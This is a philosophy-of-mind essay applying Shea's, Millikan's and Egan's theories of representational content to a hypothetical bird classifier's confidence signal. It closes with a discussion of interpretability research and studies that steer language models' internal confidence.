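Shea allows that one vehicle can have two contents because it has two uses. When a chicken sees a predator, it calls, which warns other chickens and also lets the predator know it has been seen. But Shea thinks that different uses within a single organism will often converge on a common content. People, including babies, and some animals can estimate how many dots, tones or flashes there are. They can also compare across the senses, judging, for example, whether they heard more tones than they saw dots. Their accuracy depends on the ratio of the two numbers, so 5 and 10 are easier to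 tell apart than 15 and 20.

The evidence suggests that the brain uses a single register for all these kinds of things. Shea argues that the register's activity always represents number, while another component keeps track of the kind of thing. This explains more simply how the comparisons across the senses are possible than the view that the activity represents a number of dots in one context and a number of tones in another.

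The bird classifier's gate, labeling queue and rerun routine also share one signal. The table shows how each would perform if the signal tracked one condition perfectly. The queue's score is 10 points for every unfamiliar photograph it selects, minus 1 point for every photograph selected. For the routine, the table gives the number of unreliable states it would replace and the number of runs it would waste on reliable states.

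| What the signal tracks | Gate's points | Queue's points | Routine: unreliable states replaced | Routine: wasted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, perfectly | 905 | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| Familiarity, perfectly | 490 | 270 | 20 | 10 |
| Reliability, perfectly | 760 | 80 | 120 | 0 |
| None of them perfectly (the actual signal) | 680 | 90 | 93 | 17 |

The signal "low" seems to have three contents on Shea's theory, as it does on Millikan's, because each component would benefit most from a different condition. The estimates of number differ because the same quantity matters whatever the person is counting. Reliability would be the best compromise if the three uses had to share a content, since it is the best condition for the routine and the second best for the other two. But a signal that tracked reliability perfectly would make the queue slightly worse than it is now, so reliability does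 not explain the queue's success. Shea's theory does not require the uses to share a content, and a common content is expected only where it gives the better explanation.

### When an output of 0.9 is inaccurate

The contents discussed so far have been conditions that either hold or do not, but some systems use a signal's whole range of values in a calculation. Shea's example is Rafal Bogacz's model of how the brain chooses between actions. The model estimates the probability that each action is the best one, revises the estimates as more sensory information arrives, and acts when one of them reaches a threshold. Because the calculations depend on these probabilities, Shea says that the model's states represent probability distributions.

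A representation of this kind can be more or less accurate, and Shea measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average number of extra bits needed to describe what happens if one relies on the represented distribution instead of the true one. For a signal about whether an answer is right, let *q* be the represented probability and *p* the actual proportion of right answers among those with this signal. The divergence is

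*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The divergence is 0 when *p* = *q*. If the signal represents a probability of 0.9 and 70% of the answers that get this signal are right, the divergence is 0.22 bits. If only half are right, it is 0.74 bits.

The 20 photographs that put the network into the same kind of state, 18 of marsh tits and 2 of willow tits, all get an output of 0.9 and the name "marsh tit". If this proportion is typical, the divergence is 0 and all 20 outputs are completely accurate, including the two for willow tits. The 0.9 for a willow tit is therefore not a misrepresentation, although the gate's "high" was. If the developer takes the classifier to a region where half the birds it calls marsh tits are willow tits, all of these outputs are inaccurate by 0.74 bits, even when the name is right. Shea does not equate misrepresentation with malfunction, so a change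 in the environment can cause it without a fault in any component.

One could instead compare each 0.9 with whether the answer about that photograph was right. The divergence would then be 0.15 bits for a right answer and 3.32 bits for a wrong one, which is log loss measured in bits. Even a perfect forecaster's number would be partly wrong on almost every occasion. Shea's measure avoids this because it uses the probabilities given the signal.

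On this theory, an output of 0.9 may not represent a probability of 0.9, because a number gets its content from the correlation that explains the system's success, not from how people read the digits. Suppose a head outputs 0.7 for states that lead to right answers 90% of the time, and the developer, after some trials, sets the gate to accept at 0.7. The gate does well because 90% of these answers are right, so if 0.7 represents a probability at all, it seems to represent 90%.

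Shea accepts a similar conclusion about an animal imagined by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. The animal reacts to a predator 30 feet away as if the predator were 20 feet away, and benefits from running faster. Shea holds that if fleeing at this speed is the best response to predators at 30 feet, and the animal's internal state has no other use, then the state correctly represents the predator as 30 feet away.

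A second use can change this. The planner described earlier combines the number with the penalty of 5 to work out whether to accept. For an output of 0.9, it calculates an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points per answer. If only 70% of these answers are right, the actual average is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 points. The calculation makes sense only if 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, so for the planner the output is wrong in a clear sense. A calibration error computed from the displayed numbers therefore measures misrepresentation for the planner, but not necessarily for a gate whose threshold the developer adjusted by trial.

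### Reporting and instructing

Shea also gives a test for whether content is descriptive or directive. A component has the directive content "produce *C*" if an unmediated explanation of how the system performs its task functions includes the component producing *C*. It has the descriptive content "*C* holds" if the explanation depends on *C* holding when the component is active, but not on the component having produced *C*.

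The last clause is needed because instructions tend to make their conditions true. A state that directs an animal to get sugar is usually followed by the animal's getting sugar, but this does not make the state descriptive. A single signal can still be both directive and descriptive. The brain's command to raise the right arm is directive, but it also makes muscles in the legs and pelvis tense before the arm moves, so that the person does not lose balance. The tensing helps because the arm will soon be up, and it would help just as much if something else had raised the arm. So the command also has the descriptive content that the arm is about to be up.

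For the gate, "high" has both kinds of content. The system succeeds because "high" makes the gate accept the answer and because the answer is right. The signal does nothing to make the answer right. This agrees with Millikan's account.

The planner is a harder case. Artiga objected that Millikan's theory implausibly makes every representation direct something, even if only a long list of alternatives such as "accept or hand over". Shea replies that the objection does not carry over to the newer theory, because such a list is unlikely to be a condition that explains anything. The planner succeeds because 90% of the answers marked 0.9 were right, so its input is purely descriptive. This reply is convincing for lists of actions, but it less clearly excludes a general instruction such as "allow for a greater chance of error". One could answer that the planner earns its points by accepting and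 handing over answers, and that its internal adjustments matter only as a means to this. But Shea mentions that one signal in a worm might be read as directing another part of the nervous system to be inactive, so directives about internal effects are not obviously ruled out.

### Whether the parts fit together

Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, objects that the mixed nature of Shea's theory undermines it. Sánchez distinguishes the problem of why a state has its particular content from the problem of what we gain by explaining behavior in terms of content. Shea answers the first by saying that history and correlation together determine the content, and the second by saying that robustness and a history of stabilization together make behavior suitable for such an explanation. Sánchez argues that in both cases it is hard to establish how the two parts are supposed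 to complement each other.

Shea's general reason for combining function and information is that robust outcomes, stabilization and internal states that correlate with the environment tend to occur together in nature. An outcome that a system produces robustly is more likely to bring repeated benefits, and learning or selection can then make it more robust. According to Shea, the system's history explains why it produces an outcome, and the correlations explain how it does so.

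In the bird classifier, "high" correlates with correctness, familiarity and reliability, so requiring a correlation excludes none of them. The gate's scoring rule determines which one "high" represents, and it would give the same result on Millikan's theory. One could therefore suspect that correlation is an extra condition that rarely affects the result, though the example also suggests a partial answer to this worry.

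The information condition affects the result when a signal carries no information, like the random "high" discussed earlier. It also matters when a system has several stages. The two-stage classifier has one task function, which belongs to the whole system, so function alone cannot give the stages different contents. Their contents differ because one stage correlates with reliable states and the other's output correlates with right answers. Function and information therefore complement each other here, but the theory gives no general rule for weighing them when they favor different contents.

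### Whether content depends on success

Robert Rupert questions whether success should have any role. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary with the same main title as Shea's book, Rupert (2021) argues that cognitive science mostly explains patterns of behavior, whether or not they are successful. For example, people who have read a page of text give answers that correlate with the text, and scientists want to know which processes produce this correlation. Parents may care whether the answers are good, just as farmers care whether the weather is good, but meteorology does not explain weather as good or bad.

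In some of Rupert's examples, it is hard to say what would count as success. People asked to list furniture are more likely to write "lamp" if the word "stamp" has just flashed by too fast for them to notice. People also doodle, have delusions and throw broken can openers across the room. Explanations of all of these presumably refer to representations.

Rupert points out that we cannot explain content by saying that these actions succeed or fail relative to the person's goals, because goals already have content. If we appeal to biological needs instead, it is hard to see how they account for doodles. Another proposal is that parts of the brain compute definite functions, each with correct and incorrect outputs. Rupert doubts that this will work for complex behavior, which emerges from many noisy processes that interfere with one another.

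Shea claims only to give sufficient conditions for content, so states that don't meet them might get their content in another way. This limits how much such states count against his theory, but it also means the theory may not cover much of what psychologists study.

The objection seems weaker for a bird classifier with a gate, because the developer has a score and wants to know why it is not higher. But it would still matter which pattern we are trying to explain. Rupert suggests that much of the theory might hold without the notion of success, since we could explain why a system's behavior is robust and fairly stable without calling it good. For the gate, we would then be explaining why it accepted these 890 answers and not the other 110. Reliability fits this pattern better than correctness, since the signal departs from reliability only about half as often. So the claim that "high" represents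 correctness depends on treating the 35 wrong answers that the gate accepted as failures.

### How much remains open

Shea does not expect contents to be fully determinate. The machine's *t* could represent the location of a charging point or of something worth reaching. These are different conditions, but they always coincided in the machine's history and they explain its success equally well. The frog's state is likewise indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object". Shea thinks this is the right result for simple systems, whose contents may be less precise than the words we use to express them.

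The indeterminacy shrinks when components have to work together. The monkeys' color signal might represent that most of the dots are red or that red is denser on the screen. The cue might represent that the reward depends on the color of most of the dots or on which color is denser. Their contents must match, because "most of the dots are red" combined with "the reward depends on density" would not explain the monkey's choice.

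On Shea's view, a tie on the evidential test would not make "high" indeterminate between correctness and familiarity. Suppose the trial had included only the 850 photographs for which all three conditions held and the 15 for which none did. Perfect tracking of any of the three would have scored 850 points, so the test would give a tie. Shea argues, against Fodor, that two properties can always occur together without being equally good causal explanations. Being small and black does not nourish a frog, even if everything small and black in its pond is a fly. Similarly, the gate earned its points because the answers were right. "High" would remain indeterminate only between conditions such as "the answer is right" and "accepting the answer earns a point".

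The theory therefore relies heavily on there being a fact about which explanation is better. Shea assumes that causal explanations describe relations that exist whatever anyone is interested in, and says all the sciences share this assumption. If it is false, contents depend on our interests too, though no more than other scientific claims do. The assumption is plausible when the choice is between correctness and familiarity, because the payoffs make a measurable difference. It is less secure for the first stage of the two-stage classifier, where choosing reliability as the content depended on how we prefer to divide up the processing.

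## The view that the content is borrowed from us or not settled

Shea's theory assumes that some explanations of the gate's success are better than others, regardless of anyone's interests. On other views, content depends much more directly on people, or there is no content. "High" might have content only because designers and users give it some. Its content might be a description that people choose to suit the explanation they want to give. Or the signal might represent nothing, because we can explain what the gate does by describing it as a switch.

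### Meaning that people give the signal

A mark on a thermometer means 20 degrees because the maker put it there and readers take it to mean that. The height of the liquid also tracks the liquid's volume, but the mark does not represent volume, because nobody uses the thermometer to measure it. Philosophers call content that depends on makers and users in this way derived content. An output of 0.9 could likewise mean "90% likely to be right" because the developer's manual says so and people act accordingly.

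Derived content can be wrong. If a thermometer's maker paints the scale two degrees too high, the readings are wrong even though the liquid behaves normally. The same applies to the head that outputs 0.7 for states that lead to right answers 90% of the time. On Shea's view, 0.7 seems to represent 90% if the developer has adjusted a gate to accept at that value. If its content is derived, 0.7 means 70% to people who read it that way, and it is wrong. The developer could display 0.9 instead, as one would repaint the scale.

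But it is unclear whose interpretation counts. If the manual defines "high" as meaning that the name is right, 35 of the 890 "high" outputs were wrong, including the one for the willow tit. If the developer changes the definition to "the name is probably right", one could say that none of these outputs was wrong, since 96% of the names marked "high" are right. A visitor who has not read the manual may think "high" means that the photograph is clear. This is less of a problem for thermometers, because the degree is a public standard.

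The species names also depend on people. The network outputs only a position in a list, and the developer's list pairs each position with a species. If the developer swapped "marsh tit" and "willow tit" in the list, the network would compute the same thing as before, but its answer for the willow tit photograph would be right. One could reply that training had already connected that position with marsh tits, so the new list would misreport what the network had learned. This reply assumes that training can give a network's outputs a content of their own.

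### Whether training gives a network its own content

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the internal states of some language models can have meaning that doesn't depend on human interpreters. They start from a problem the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised about older AI programs. In his example, a system that knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. It can look up which symbols follow which, but nothing connects the symbols to the world, so any meaning they have depends on human interpreters.

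Language models that learn only from text depend on people for their connection to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this dependence affects how the models' states get their meaning but doesn't prevent them from having meaning apart from our interpretation. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

A connection of this kind does not explain error, so Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to functions to explain it. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next word, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. When developers fine-tune a model on human feedback, people rank its outputs by norms such as truthfulness, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. Training then rewards the language model for outputs that the second model rates highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude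 that the language model acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false one is a misrepresentation in its own right. They do not claim that the model understands anything.

By the same reasoning, a head trained on right/wrong labels has the proximate function of matching the labels and the ultimate function of indicating whether the name is right. Its "high" for the willow tit would then be wrong whatever the manual said. This account still needs a rule for how far back to trace the causes of a label, as the earlier discussion of graders showed. It also does not cover a signal that no feedback has shaped, such as the agreement among five sampled answers, for which derived content seems to be the better account.

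### Egan's view that content is a gloss

Frances Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that no special relation connects a mental state with what it is about, and that people attribute content to mental states for practical reasons. On this view, a scientific theory of vision specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the steps and physical structures involved, and the facts about the environment that make the computation useful. A scientist who adds that some structure represents an edge is giving a gloss, or informal description, of what the theory has already explained.

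Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* discusses a theory on which the brain plans a reach by subtracting the hand's position from the target's. A sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure are relative to the home port can do the same subtraction to set a course. The mathematical description therefore applies in any environment. Similarly, the bird classifier's head would compute the same function of the network's activations in a region where half the birds it calls marsh tits are willow tits. The calculation would contain no mistake, and its output of 0.9 would be wrong only if someone glossed it as the chance that the name is right.

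Egan says that a theorist may interpret the frog's state as representing a fly, food or a small dark moving thing, depending on whether they want to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how its prey-catching mechanism works. With such an interpretation, or gloss, the theorist can then sort occurrences of the state into accurate ones and mistakes. The table does this for the 1,000 photographs, with "low" glossed as the opposite of "high".

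| Gloss on "high" | What it helps to explain | Mistaken "high" outputs | Mistaken "low" outputs | "High" for the willow tit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Why the gate scores 680 and not 905 | 35 | 50 | Mistaken |
| The photograph is familiar | Which photographs the training set lacks | 10 | 90 | Accurate |
| The internal state is reliable | How the head sorts the network's states | 27 | 17 | Accurate |

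On Egan's view, the gate's engineer can call the "high" for the willow tit an error, the person who collects new training photographs can call it accurate, and neither is wrong. Millikan's theory also allows the signal to have several contents, but each requires a component with a suitable history. Egan doesn't require this, so the collector could use the familiarity gloss even if the developer had never installed the labeling queue.

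In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) defends the explanatory role of content and describes the gloss as a way of marketing one's research, governed only by pragmatic principles. This makes the choice of gloss sound freer than it is in the bird example. If "high" is no more common for ducks than for other birds, glossing it as "this is a duck" would not help explain anything.

Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* (2020) that Shea's theory also depends on such choices. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the frog's state. Shea prefers "nutritious flying object" because the state's correlation with such objects explains the frog's success without relying on a further correlation. Egan replies that this explanation is simpler only because we have already specified the task as getting nutrients. The correlation is no more direct than the others.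 If content is a natural fact, our preference for simple explanations cannot determine it.

Shea replies that content depends on what caused the behavior to persist, not on what caused the internal state. Suppose a cell in a rat's brain is active at a certain place in a maze, where there is a black dot on the floor, and setting off from there in a certain direction leads to food. The cell's activity also correlates with the dot, but the route led to food because of where the rat was. Shea compares this to weighing scales, which tip because of an object's mass even if its volume correlates with its mass. Explanations that cite the cause may also be simpler, but their simplicity does not determine the content.

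This reply works for the choice between correctness and familiarity, because the gate's losses depend on whether the name is right. Egan's view is more attractive for the first stage of the two-stage classifier, where the case for reliability depended on how we divide up the processing. It seems reasonable for an engineer to gloss that stage's output either way.

Egan regards vehicles as real physical structures and their contents as glosses. Another objection to this view is that neuroscientists cannot identify the vehicles without assigning contents, as Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. Neuroscientists look for a signal that correlates with some variable, such as the appearance of a cue, provisionally take the signal to represent that variable, and then revise their views of the vehicle and its content together. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan will have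 to either be a pragmatist about vehicles too or accept that contents are real.

The bird classifier's "high" and "low" avoid this problem because an engineer can identify them without deciding what they represent. But a researcher who searches a network's activations for a direction that predicts right answers has used correctness to find the vehicle. A search for a direction that predicts familiarity might find a different one.

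### Whether a switch represents anything

A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends with the temperature and opens or closes a circuit. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, says that calling the strip a representation of temperature would not help us predict or explain anything we couldn't from the chain of causes alone. The gate seems similar, since it accepts an answer whenever a number in memory is 1.

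Egan discusses a more general view held by Noam Chomsky, who argues that scientific theories of vision use no notion of content and that talk of misperception and error reflects our own interests. On this view, the classifier's "high" for the willow tit caused the gate to accept a wrong name, and the developer lost five points, but there is no further fact that the signal was wrong.

Shea thinks this leaves something out. A robin in sunlight and a robin in fog produce different activations, but the classifier can name both correctly and accept both answers. A separate causal account of each photograph would omit what most of the accepted cases have in common, which is that the name was right. On Shea's view, content captures such patterns, so correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. According to Salay, this is also how Shea's theory excludes thermostats,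 which do not pursue an outcome despite obstacles. The gate alone is as simple as a thermostat, but the whole system of network, head and gate is more complex.

Salay objects that Shea compares content-based explanations only with very detailed causal ones. There are other ways to describe large-scale patterns without mentioning representation, such as dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's state changes over time.

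Egan adds that we can describe the common pattern as just a correlation. The gate scored 680 because 855 of its 890 accepted answers were right, and saying that "high" represents right answers is only a convenient way to put this. Shea replies that correlations may explain how a system produces an outcome but not why that outcome counts as a success. Of the accepted answers, 863 came from reliable states and only 855 were right, so we need to know why the developer kept the gate to see that the goal was right answers. However, we can also state the gate's history without using the word "represents". For a system this simple, "content" seems to be little more than a short way of referring to the function and the correlation together.

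A stricter definition would exclude the signal for a different reason. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* is about representations with three marks:

- They stand for something in particular.
- The system uses them in a way that is sensitive to what they stand for.
- When they are wrong, this is a failure by the system's own organization, not just in the judgment of an observer.

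When the classifier labels a willow tit "marsh tit", the gate accepts the label and nothing in the classifier detects the failure, so the signal seems to lack the third mark. It would come closer to having it if lost points led to further training.

The paper objects that teleosemantics presupposes a system with an organized use for its states, and it extends this objection to other theories of content. The language of thought hypothesis, on which thinking is computation over mental symbols, assumes that those symbols are already in place. The paper says that a view like Egan's has the same problem, because something must first make a system eligible for interpretation. The origin of the bird classifier's organized use is easier to explain, since a developer connected the signal to the gate. But this means that the organization that makes the signal eligible for a content came from a person's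 plans.

### Misrepresentation in interpretability research

The question of when a signal is wrong also affects research that looks inside a network to find out what it represents. Baker and colleagues distinguish research that treats representations as states carrying information from research that also requires that the system can use the information, or that it does. To show the limits of information, they compare a person with normal sight to a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. Both people's visual states carry the same amount of information about the scene, but the person with the glasses reaches to the wrong side, and measuring the information does not reveal this error.

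*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue, makes a related point about interpretability methods. Suppose a network has an activation pattern for horses that sometimes occurs when the picture shows a cow at night. A researcher who relies on correlations may conclude that the pattern has several meanings, even though it means "horse" and the network is sometimes mistaken. In the bird classifier, a researcher might find activations that are strong in exactly the 890 "high" cases. Those activations could represent that the answer is right, in which case they are wrong 35 times, or they could represent some mixture of conditions, in which case they are never wrong.

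Correlations are weaker evidence of what a network represents when the network is larger. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models allow more chance correlations between activations and other properties. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, many reported similarities between the internal representations of different models disappeared. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers who make strong claims about what a model represents should identify the vehicles (the internal states that carry the content), trace their causal role, and explain how they contribute to success and failure.

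Tracing causal roles does not by itself settle the signal's content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that a vehicle's content sometimes corresponds to its role in a simpler causal model of what the network computes, and requires that misrepresentation be possible. A researcher could change the signal from "low" to "high" and find that the gate now accepts the answer. That result fits a model in which the signal stands for a right answer as well as it fits one in which the signal stands for a reliable state.

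*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) mentions another family of theories, on which internal states represent things by having a matching structure, as a map does. But Coelho Mollo and Millière note that such matches are trivial to find. For example, reliable states have higher proportions of both right answers and familiar photographs than unreliable states do, so a head that gives reliable states higher numbers matches the order of the states on both measures.

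The dialogue suggests examining what training optimized an activation pattern for, as teleosemantics would. A commenter objects that perceptions can be wrong about things that no process optimized them for, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet, and proposes looking at predictions instead. If someone sees a cow at night, confidently expects to see a horse when the light comes on and then sees a cow, they were wrong. They would not have been wrong if they had thought it could be either animal.

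The planner's signal in the bird example passes this test for having content that can be wrong, because the planner uses it to predict an average gain that the actual results may not match. The gate makes no prediction, so the test doesn't determine whether its signal has such content. The commenter's proposal and the dialogue's could also disagree about what a number represents when training optimized it to indicate familiarity and a planner uses it to predict right answers.

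## When a signal is trained for one purpose and used for another

Engineers often find a new use for a number that a network already produces, so the number's training may point to one content and its use to another. To compare what the accounts imply, suppose that the bird classifier's signal has one of five histories:

- A borrowed probability. The developer trained the network only to name birds. Engineers later applied a threshold to its largest class probability and sent the resulting "high" or "low" to the gate.
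- An unconnected head. The developer trained a head on right/wrong labels but never connected its output to anything.
- A reused head. The developer trained the same head on the same labels, then connected it only to the queue that selects unfamiliar photographs for labeling.
- A head and gate trained together. The developer trained both on the points the gate earns.
- An outside probe. A researcher fitted a probe to one of the network's hidden layers, using right/wrong labels, and saved its outputs in a spreadsheet.

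Suppose also that the signal gives the same outputs for the 1,000 photographs, 890 "high" and 110 "low", whichever history it has. The table shows what "high" represents according to Usher's version of the correlation view, the training view, and Millikan's and Shea's theories.

| History | Correlation | Training | Millikan | Shea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed probability | Reliable state | The bird is of the named species | Right answer | Right answer |
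| Unconnected head | Reliable state | Right answer or reliable state | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reused head | Reliable state | Right answer or reliable state | Familiar photograph | Familiar photograph |
| Head and gate trained together | Reliable state | Answer worth accepting | Right answer | Right answer |
| Outside probe | Reliable state | Right answer or reliable state | Nothing | Nothing |

The correlation view assigns the signal the same content in every row because it depends only on the counts. Millikan's and Shea's accounts agree with each other in every row because both tie content to what the signal does in a working system. The main dispute is therefore between accounts based on training and accounts based on use.

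### Where training and use disagree

With the borrowed probability, log loss compared the number for "marsh tit" with whether the bird was a marsh tit, so on the training view the number is about the bird. This usually makes no difference, because the name "marsh tit" is right exactly when the bird is a marsh tit. But suppose engineers add a filter that uses each photograph's location, and it changes the willow tit's name from "marsh tit" to "willow tit". The old "high" still reaches the gate, which accepts the corrected name and earns a point. This "high" was wrong on the training view but accurate on Millikan's theory. An engineer would probably say that the number was wrong and the gate accepted the right name by luck, which favors the training view here.

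The unconnected head is harder to judge. Suppose the developer connects it to the gate on a Tuesday without changing a weight. It seems strange that a "high" for a photograph meant nothing on Monday, while an identical "high" for the same photograph means on Tuesday that the answer is right. A defender of Millikan could reply that meanings often begin this way. If a swimming club decides on Tuesday that a red flag means the pool is closed, a red flag left on the roof on Monday did not mean that. But training had adjusted the head to match right answers, whereas nobody had adjusted the flag to match the state of the pool. So the head has a better claim to content than the flag, though whether it has content makes no practical difference until someone uses the output.

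The accounts based on training and use differ on whether 60 of the reused head's 110 "low" outputs were accurate. In 50 of these, the network misnamed a familiar bird, so "low" was accurate if it represents a wrong answer and mistaken if it represents an unfamiliar photograph. In the other 10, the network correctly named an unfamiliar bird, so the reverse is true.

One might object that the queue merely uses a signal of wrong answers as evidence of unfamiliarity, just as a doctor can use a thermometer to detect infections without changing what it measures. But the thermometer has many other uses that depend on temperature, while the reused head has none that depend on right answers. Shea's test also supports the unfamiliarity reading. The queue earns points when "low" coincides with an unfamiliar photograph. A correlation with wrong answers explains those points only if we add that wrong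 answers are more often about unfamiliar photographs than right answers are (15 of 95, compared with 15 of 905). If the developer connected the gate as well, the thermometer would be a closer parallel.

When the head and gate learn together, the points they earn do not determine which number from 0 to 1 the head outputs for a given chance of being correct. Suppose the gate accepts an answer when the head's output *c* is at least *t*. For any increasing function *g*, a head that outputs *g*(*c*) and a gate that accepts at *g*(*t*) accept the same answers and earn the same points. Training on points could therefore produce numbers as far from the actual chances as in the earlier example, where 0.7 marked 90%, and the gate's score would not correct them.

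The same training makes "high" the best output for a state that leads to 17 right answers in 20. If "high" means that the answer is worth accepting, all 20 outputs were accurate. On Millikan's theory, three of them were mistakes because those answers were wrong. The training view's result reflects the policy that training rewarded, while Millikan's reflects what made accepting each answer a gain or a loss.

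The outside probe involves two possible vehicles of representation, the probe's output and the pattern of activations it reads. The output has a function because the researcher fitted the probe to labels, but nothing in the network uses it, so on the use-based theories any content it has comes from the researcher's reading of the spreadsheet. Fitting the probe does not change the activation pattern, so whether that pattern represents anything depends on what the network does with it, which experiments would have to test.

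### When a new use becomes established

The verdict for the reused head assumes that the queue has become established. That could happen when the developer connects the queue, when the queue first finds an unfamiliar photograph, or when the developer decides to keep it because it works.

If a signal's content depends on whether its use succeeds, that content can depend on luck. The queue gains 9 points for each unfamiliar photograph it selects and loses 1 for each familiar one. If the 110 photographs marked "low" arrive in random order, there is about a 12% chance that the first ten are all familiar. A developer who checked the score then would find −10 and might remove the queue, although the full run would have earned 90 points. In that case, the signal would never come to represent unfamiliarity.

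If the signal got its content only when the developer kept the gate, then the 35 wrong answers rated "high" in the gate's trial were also not misrepresentations. Yet they lowered the score by 175 points, from 855 to 680. A natural reply is that the developer was already looking for a signal of right answers, so the purpose came before the trial. This explains why one can criticize a new component on its first day. But it bases the content on the developer's intentions, which Shea mostly sets aside as a source of functions.

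Retraining changes what the signal represents gradually. Suppose the developer continues to train the reused head, but with familiarity labels for half of the examples. For unreliable states, the best output would be 0.375 with right/wrong labels alone and 0.833 with familiarity labels alone. With squared error and an equal mixture, the best output is their average, 0.604, which is the wrong proportion for both kinds of label. If the developer then uses only familiarity labels, the output moves to 0.833. There seems to be no exact step at which the content changes, and a theory that required one would be more precise than the training history supports.

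A reasonable rule is that a new use changes a signal's content when that use explains why the signal is still there in its present form. One lucky success does not meet this condition, but a decision to keep the queue because of its score does. Some cases remain borderline, such as a queue that a developer leaves running for a year because nobody remembers it exists.

### Weights without a history

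The hardest case for rules about history is a signal that has none. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a duplicate of a person formed by chance, and the equivalent here is a head whose weights match the trained ones by chance. Such a match is extremely unlikely even for a tiny head, since 20 weights of 8 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰ possible settings, or about 10⁴⁸. But the case shows what each account depends on.

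On the correlation view, the chance duplicate's "high" has the same content as the original's if both receive the same photographs. The duplicate's "high" represents nothing on the training view, and it represents nothing at first on Millikan's and Shea's theories if the gate is new and untested. These conclusions may seem strange, because an engineer who compared the two files could find no difference and would correct the same outputs in both.

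One reply is that the engineer is judging whether the head suits a purpose, which requires knowing the purpose but not how the weights were produced. This would also explain why the engineer could criticize the outputs of a random head, which are useless.

An ordinary copy is different because it exists because the original succeeded. If the developer copies the head and gate to a second website because they worked on the first, the copy's signal already has a history at its first upload, just as a newborn animal's heart has a function before it has pumped much blood. If the developer copies only the unconnected head, the copy has no successful use to inherit.

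On Shea's view, as Landau and Keren describe it, Swampman could still gain content by learning from feedback. A classifier with fixed weights does not learn, so for it to gain content, someone else would have to respond to its successes.

Suppose a developer generates random heads, tries each one with the gate and keeps the first that scores more than the 430 points earned by accepting everything. Chance produced the weights, but the score explains why this head is in use. Mutations also arise by chance, and natural selection can still give the resulting traits functions. The problem in the Swampman case is therefore that the head has not yet affected anything by being right, not that its weights are random.

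### Interventions on a language model's confidence

The verdicts on the borrowed probability and the outside probe depend partly on whether language models use their own confidence. A model's probabilities for the next word were not designed to measure confidence, and engineers can read them even if the model's behavior doesn't depend on them. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the model's activations while it runs.

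Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions, and then asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%. The probability recorded in the first round predicted when it would abstain far better than the difficulty of the question did. According to the fitted threshold, GPT-4o abstained half the time when that probability was 77%.

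For another model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers subtracted its average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence ones. They then steered the model by adding the resulting direction to its activations or subtracting it. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence.

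This is good evidence that the activations affect abstention, but weaker evidence that a signal of correctness affects it. The study defined high and low confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so steering along this direction may partly push the model toward or away from abstaining. Shifts in probability from abstaining to answering accounted for 67% of the effect, but those shifts are nearly the same thing as the change in behavior.

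The result bears on Millikan's and Shea's verdicts on the borrowed probability. If the model already uses this signal to decide whether to answer, the signal could have use-based content before any engineer attaches a threshold. The experiment with instructed thresholds supports this. GPT-4o abstained more when told to require more confidence, though it did not follow the instruction exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a required level of only about 46%.

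*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies the confidence that a model states in words. The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its answer and asked it to rate the answer. The rating changed when they steered the activations at the line break just after the answer, even though the request for a rating came later in the text. They also replaced the activations there with those from a different question. Activations from a low-rated question lowered a high rating by more than a swap between two high-rated questions changed it. This suggests that later parts of the network use the state at the line break to produce the rating, which makes them plausible consumers in Millikan's sense.

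The same study found positions where probes could predict whether the answer was right but steering did not change the rating. The accounts differ most about the outside probe in this case. The activations at such a position may represent correctness on the correlation view, but they do not on Millikan's and Shea's theories if nothing uses them. The experiment tested only the effect on the stated rating, so the activations might affect something else.

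A confidence state can also influence whether a model changes its answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to check its answers to 7,227 trivia questions and then answer again. The model endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed, and overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer and then restored the activations at the line break, the model regained some of its ability to detect errors. So the model seems to use one state both to rate an answer and to check it, as the gate and the routine can both use the bird signal.

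*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models became more confident in an answer, and more likely to keep it, when they could see that they had already given it. They also gave too much weight to advice that opposed their answer. If confidence controls whether a model keeps an answer, these biases cause it to keep some wrong answers and drop some right ones. On Millikan's theory, these biases would be errors in a signal about correctness only if the signal's use had persisted because it helped the model keep right answers.

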